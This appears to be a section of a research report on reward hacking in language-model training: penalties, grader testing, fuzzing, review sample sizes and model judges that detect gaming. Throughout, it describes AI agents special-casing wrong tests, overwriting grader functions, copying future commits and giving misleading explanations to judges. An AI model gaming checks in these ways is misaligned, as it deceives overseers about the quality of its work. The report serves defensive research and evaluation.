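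Penalties work best when detection is nearly perfect. Khalifa and colleagues tried penalties of several sizes in their number game, where a file check catches every gamed reply. All of them cut gaming to below 20% while preserving performance on the task. Larger penalties worked better, and their effect carried over to other tasks. As the penalty increased, the 7-billion-parameter model's gaming rate fell from 38% to 15% on HumanEval and from 14% to 3% on a set of LeetCode problems. They recommend removing gamed examples from the data used before reinforcement learning if a one-time check is feasible, and otherwise applying a penalty during training.

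### Gaming learned from honest outputs

Removing every gamed output from the training data may not be enough, because honest outputs can carry traces of how the model produced them. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Ariana Azarbal and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini short coding problems, each with one wrong test in the prompt. They used a system prompt to urge the model to pass all tests, even by special-casing the wrong one, and the model special-cased it in 28% of its replies. The researchers drew ten replies per problem and kept only the honest ones, which left 146 examples. They filtered the replies with a model judge and by hand, and the check by hand caught two or three special-cased programs that the judge had missed.

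They then trained the model on these examples. The model gamed less afterwards when the examples kept the original system prompt, as one would expect, but when the researchers removed that prompt from the examples, it gamed new problems of the same kind more than it had before training.

The likely cause is the reasoning that came before the honest programs. Half of the examples mentioned the tests, and in 32% the model said it intended to pass them. In one example, the function had to return the smallest of three numbers, but a test wrongly expected 20 for the inputs 10, 20 and 0. The model considered a workaround for that test, then wrote `return min(x, y, z)`. Training on such an example without the system prompt rewards a correct program, but it also teaches the model to think about getting around tests when nobody has asked it to.

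The same examples increased gaming in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had already gamed often. In every model, though, removing the prompt led to more gaming than keeping it. The researchers didn't train on the programs without the reasoning, which would have tested their explanation more directly. They confirmed the effect only on this task and a multiple-choice version of it, and they think it is almost certainly not why leading models game tests today.

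*Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*, later work by the same group, reversed the procedure. The model writes its replies under a prompt that discourages gaming, and training then pairs those replies with a prompt that permits it. This made models less likely to special-case wrong tests or overwrite the function that grades them, with no change to the reward. A developer who filters training data should therefore record the prompt that produced each example as well as the grader's verdict.

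## Testing the scorer and finding what it misses

The penalties in the previous section only work if the grader's record is accurate. A grader can have bugs like any other program, so a developer should test it before using it to rank or train models. The table applies six checks to the prime task, in the order in which to run them:

| Check | Input | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Known correct outputs | the working function, and a correct one written differently | both pass |
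| Known wrong outputs | the list of tested primes | fails |
| Empty outputs | a blank reply, a function that does nothing, "I don't know" | none pass, and only the last counts as an abstention |
| Altered solutions | the working function with `d * d < n` instead of `d * d <= n` | fails, because it accepts 9 |
| Strict and lenient rules | the same replies, graded with and without held-out tests | the developer can explain every disagreement |
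| Hand-reviewed sample | real replies, drawn at random | reviewer and grader rarely disagree |

Known correct outputs come first because a grader that rejects everything would pass the next three checks.

### Correct and empty outputs

For the first check, the developer needs several correct solutions written independently, because on repository tasks the original fix passes even tests so narrow that they reject every other valid fix.

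For short answers, a program can generate correct variants to test the scorer. *Where the Verifier Fails* rewrites reference answers in ways that can't change their mathematical meaning, so every rejection is an error and needs no human review. Four common grader configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewrites, and two configurations of one library disagreed on 49.9% of them. For the default LaTeX configuration, spaces and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures on formats it was supposed to handle. Better normalisation could probably prevent most of these failures.

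Empty outputs matter most when a model judge grades them. *Checking the Checkers* describes experiments in which judges graded replies containing only a symbol or a stock opening phrase. On average, Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6% of them and GPT-4o accepted 14.6%. In one training run with such a judge, 94% of the model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". In another experiment, five of ten runs collapsed, mostly into empty replies. The rule suggested earlier for screening answers before judging would have blocked the empty replies.

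### Fuzzing a grader

Fuzzing means running a program on many generated inputs to find ones it handles badly. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) applies fuzzing to graders for arithmetic answers, Python functions and tool calls. A tool call is a short text in JSON format in which a model names a program to run and supplies its inputs, such as the recipient of an email.

For each kind of task, Ray wrote one grader with typical bugs and a stricter one. The buggy arithmetic grader accepted a reply if the right number appeared before a wrong final answer. The buggy tool-call grader checked that the required fields were present but didn't check their contents, so an email to the wrong person passed. The buggy code grader accepted programs that printed the expected result instead of returning it. Ray then generated outputs with known labels and ran both graders on them. Any output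 the buggy grader accepts and the strict one rejects points to a fault.

Adding the missing checks one at a time showed which ones mattered most:

| Task | Share of wrong outputs accepted as Ray added checks |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 83% at first; 23% with a required answer marker; still 23% after rejecting contradictory answers; 0% with a tight numeric comparison |
| Tool calls | 87% at first; 75% after checking the tool's name; 37% after checking the inputs; 25% after rejecting extra fields; 12% after rejecting duplicate fields; 0% after rejecting any surrounding text |
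| Code | 55% at first; 26% once printed text no longer counted; 0% with hidden tests |

Ray planted these bugs and chose the mix of test cases, so the percentages don't estimate how often real graders fail. The main tool-call and code experiments also contained no correct outputs, so a grader that rejected everything would have looked perfect. When Ray tested jsonschema, an existing library for checking JSON, it accepted none of 80 wrong tool calls, but only because it couldn't read any of them. Ray recommends reporting a grader's error rates together with the number of outputs it could read.

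Ray also tested two graders based on existing mathematics libraries. Math-Verify accepted all 40 correct answers and 10 of 60 wrong ones. All ten contained the right number in a sentence without the required answer marker, so they are false passes only if the marker is part of the task. A stricter grader based on SymPy accepted all 40 correct answers and none of the wrong ones. Ray describes this as a trade-off because the stricter grader could parse only 76 of the 100 replies, compared with 90 for Math-Verify. The stricter grader didn't reject any correct answers in this test, but it could if a model used correct formats that the 40 examples didn't include.

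Bugs like these are easy to find by trial and error. Ray sampled replies from a fixed pool and submitted them to the buggy graders. Two attempts were enough to find an exploit in 94 of 100 trials for arithmetic and 98 of 100 for tool calls. A simple learning procedure then chose among the arithmetic replies according to their reward. With the buggy grader, the reward reached 0.97, but only 17% of replies were correct as judged by the strict grader. With the strict grader as the reward, the reward was 0.91 and 91% of replies were correct. A language model writes its own replies instead of choosing from a pool, so these experiments don't predict how quickly one would find the same bugs.

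### How many outputs to review by hand

Fuzzing covers only the mistakes its author thought of. A reviewer who reads real outputs can find others and estimate the grader's error rate.

Suppose a reviewer checks 200 accepted outputs, drawn at random, and finds that 10 are wrong. The estimated share of wrong outputs is $\hat p = 0.05$. For a sample of size n, a common 95% interval (the Wilson interval) is

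$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96.$$

With these numbers, the interval is (0.0596 ± 0.0317)/1.0192, or 2.7% to 9.0%, so the true rate could be almost twice the estimate. Narrowing the interval to about two percentage points either side takes roughly 460 outputs, and one point takes about 1,800. If the reviewer checks about 300 outputs and finds no errors, we can conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%.

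These numbers assume that errors are independent, but graders often make the same error on several replies to one question. With the correlation of 0.53 mentioned earlier for groups of eight, 200 replies to 25 questions carry about as much information as 42 independent ones, because

$$\frac{200}{1 + (8-1)\times 0.53} \approx 42.$$

The reviewer should therefore take one reply per question. The reviewer should also draw a separate sample of rejected outputs, because only those can contain false fails.

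Reviews can also improve training directly. Moya and colleagues use audited outputs to add a correction to the training signal. They show that when the correction outweighs the reward the grader gives to errors it accepts, those errors become less likely and correct outputs more likely. In their experiments, which included a language model, this worked even when they audited only some of the outputs.

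### What 58 studies of grader errors found

*Checking the Checkers* (October 2026) compares 58 studies of grader errors. Its main conclusion is that the harm an error does depends more on whether the model can learn to trigger it than on how often it occurs. That fits the experiments at the start of this report, where random errors did little damage but a magic word ruined training.

For random errors, the review uses a simple formula. Let f be the share of wrong outputs that the grader accepts and g the share of correct outputs that it rejects. A correct output then earns 1 − g on average and a wrong one earns f, so the difference that training can learn from is

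$$J = 1 - f - g.$$

A grader that accepts 5% of wrong outputs and rejects 15% of correct ones has J = 1 − 0.05 − 0.15 = 0.8, and the model should learn at about 80% of the normal speed. At J = 0 it learns nothing, and below 0 it learns to produce wrong outputs. But two graders with the same J can have different effects. In a code experiment with J = 0.3, the model scored 16.0 when most grading errors were false fails and 14.6 when most were false passes, compared with 20.8 with a clean grader. The formula also doesn't apply to errors that a model can learn to trigger.

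A grader's error rates can change as the model improves. One judge without reference answers rejected 68% of wrong outputs from a weak model but only 17% of those from a stronger one. It also rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. According to the review, a similar shift in graders with reference answers is plausible but not yet proven. The review recommends measuring both kinds of error on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training, and reporting them with the grader's version and settings.

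Fixing a known exploit doesn't rule out new ones. In one study, researchers retrained judges to reject tricks they had discovered, and the average number of false passes during training fell from 655 to 42. They then searched again and found new tricks that the retrained judges accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time. Developers should repeat the fuzzing after each fix.

The evidence comes from a narrow range of models and tasks. Of the 46 studies that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and most of the tasks were mathematical. The review found no studies of how grader errors affect the training of agents on long tasks.

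### What the scored output does not show

Even a grader without bugs checks only what its author specified. Gabor and colleagues describe an early example from GenProg, a program that repairs code by trial and error. Given the task of sorting a list, it produced code that returned an empty list, which passed because the test checked only whether the output was in order. Held-out tests with the same gap wouldn't have caught this, just as held-out tests didn't catch the EvilGenie heuristics that passed every test. Proof checkers have the same limitation. Lean can guarantee that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement expresses the intended problem. *Checking the Checkers* reports 4,833 findings from an audit of five Lean benchmarks, including statements that were trivially true and others that were impossible to prove.

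A right answer can also come from wrong reasoning. Suppose a model has to simplify 16/64 and crosses out the two sixes. It gets 1/4, which is correct, so the grader accepts it. The same method turns 13/39 into 1/9 instead of 1/3, so a second question would expose the error. A grader could read the written reasoning, but the shortcut may not appear there. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) instead measures how much reasoning effort goes into an answer, and reports that this reveals gaming in mathematics and code even when the written reasoning doesn't show it.

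Tests also don't measure whether other programmers could maintain the code. The best evidence on this comes from METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project.) Four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 patches by five models from 2024 and 2025, without knowing who or what had written them. They also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had accepted years before, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68 to allow for differences between reviewers.

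After this adjustment, maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Some rejections were for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, but others were for bugs, such as failing to fix the reported problem or breaking other code. The gap between test scores and acceptance therefore measures more than maintainability. The adjustment is also imprecise because it relies on only 47 human patches. The 95% interval for their 68% acceptance rate runs from about 54% to 80%. A raw acceptance rate of 34% for AI patches, which METR would report as 50%, could therefore correspond to an adjusted rate between 43% and 63%.

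METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. Newer models may also do better.

Finally, a grader that reads only the submitted output has no record of what the agent did elsewhere. For example, Gabor and colleagues mention cases in which agents on SWE-bench looked at future commits, which are changes developers made to the project after the task's starting point. A patch copied from one of these commits can pass every test and look like ordinary work. Detecting this behaviour requires logs of the agent's commands and network connections, and a person or program to read them.

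### How well model judges detect gaming

A model judge can read code, reasoning and logs, so it might notice what fixed rules miss. Published results disagree widely. The poorest come from TRACE, a benchmark that Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) introduced in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*. (The reasoning-effort method above, also called TRACE, is unrelated.) The benchmark contains 517 conversations between a user and a coding agent, averaging 26 turns. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the conversations, and three software engineers checked them. The agent games the task in 268 of them.

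| Benchmark and judge | What the judge reads | Gamed cases | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvilGenie, GPT-5 | problem and final program | 12 | 10 caught |
| ImpossibleBench, short problems, Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 | full record of the run | 193 | 86–89% caught |
| ImpossibleBench, repository tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 | full record | 2,371 | 42–50% caught |
| ImpossibleBench, repository tasks, Claude Opus 4 | full record | 2,371 | 57–65% caught |
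| TRACE, GPT-5.2 | one record at a time | 268 | macro-F1 of 0.45 |
| TRACE, GPT-5.2 | several records together | 268 | macro-F1 of 0.63 |

Twelve cases are too few to support Gabor and colleagues' claim that judges are highly effective. By the formula above, the 95% interval for 10 out of 12 is 55% to 95%, which includes both the ImpossibleBench results for short problems and Claude Opus 4's much lower results for repository tasks. GPT-5 caught every gamed program on the problems with sound tests, but there were only about four of them. People mainly reviewed programs that a detector had flagged, so the 12 cases wouldn't include gaming that every detector missed.

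The TRACE figures are macro-F1 scores, the measure used earlier for debate judges, although the paper sometimes wrongly describes them as detection rates. A coin flip would score about 0.50 on this mix of records, so 0.45 is very poor. A judge that flagged 15% of the gamed records and none of the honest ones would score 0.47.

The type of task explains part of the difference. A contest solution is one short program, so a list of expected outputs stands out. A repository task can involve changes to several files, and recognising a change that only satisfies the tests requires knowing how the software should behave. TRACE is harder still because the researchers asked for subtle gaming and included honest records that look suspicious. It also covers 54 kinds of gaming, including raising a time limit instead of making slow code faster. Judges had more trouble with gaming that can be recognised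 only from the meaning of the task than with gaming visible in the code, while people did well on both.

The judge's accuracy also depends on what it reads, and more information doesn't always help. In EvilGenie, GPT-5 judged the code without seeing the tests. Both cases it missed involved a problem with a wrong test, and without that test, code written to pass it could look like an honest mistake. A full record would have shown the test, but it also includes the agent's explanations, which can mislead the judge. In one ImpossibleBench task, the agent had to stop using an outdated option name, but the altered test required the old name to take priority. Claude Opus 4.1 satisfied the test and described this as backward compatibility. Claude Opus 4, as the judge, accepted the explanation, although Zhong and colleagues had warned it about that excuse in the prompt. A summary of the TRACE paper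 for general readers reports that an agent's false assurances or a careless user in the conversation can also sway judges.

In TRACE, comparing several records helped the judge, particularly when more of them were honest, probably because it could see what ordinary work looks like. A training program already produces replies in groups, so this comparison would be easy to add.

Judges do much better when they answer one precise question. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) gave judges yes-or-no questions about long outputs, such as whether an assistant had avoided revealing its hidden instructions. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on "yes" cases and accuracy on "no" cases. On coding records averaging 49,400 tokens, GPT-5.4 reached 89.4%, close to human annotators' 90.5%. On research reports, Gemini 3.1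 Pro Preview reached 94.7% and humans 94.5%. However, the researchers had removed ambiguous questions, which are the hardest to judge.

Putting four or five questions in one prompt lowered every tested judge's score on the coding records, often by ten points or more. A stricter prompt raised Qwen3.5-27B's score by 11.8 points but lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2, so a prompt that works for one judge may not suit another. Repeating a question and taking the majority verdict helped a little, and most of the gain came from the first three to five votes.

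Adding a different judge helps less than the low overlap between judges' errors suggests. Peng and colleagues found an average overlap of 20.6% between the errors of three leading judges on the coding records. If two judges each made independent errors on 13% of the records, they would share only about 7% of their combined errors. The higher observed overlap suggests that the judges have weaknesses in common. *Checking the Checkers* cites a study in which nine leading judges together provided about as much information as two independent ones.

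### Where human review is still needed

When gaming is rare, most of a judge's flags may be false alarms. Gabor and colleagues cite an evaluation of GPT-5 in which METR found gaming in 18 of 789 runs. The judge missed 16.7% of gamed runs and flagged 4.6% of honest ones. If both rates come from those 789 runs, the judge correctly flagged about 15 runs and wrongly flagged about 35. A developer who penalised every flagged run without review would mostly penalise honest runs.

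The developer needs to review unflagged outputs too, because the flagged ones don't show how many gamed outputs the judge missed. Suppose a judge flags 500 of 10,000 passing outputs, and 2% of the other 9,500 are gamed. Those 190 gamed outputs would get full marks. A random sample of 300 unflagged outputs would contain about six of them, enough to show that the judge misses some gaming and what kind it misses. The developer can then add a rule for that kind or ask the judge a more specific question.

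People also have to decide what counts as gaming or acceptable code, as with the table of results for NumPy's exponential function or a patch that works but ignores the project's style. Reviewers may disagree on such cases, as METR's maintainers did with the projects' earlier decisions. It is therefore worth having two people label part of the sample independently, settle their disagreements, and write down their decisions as instructions for later reviewers and the judge. Repository tasks need the largest share of this work, because judges missed the most gaming there and a reviewer has to understand the software to notice it.
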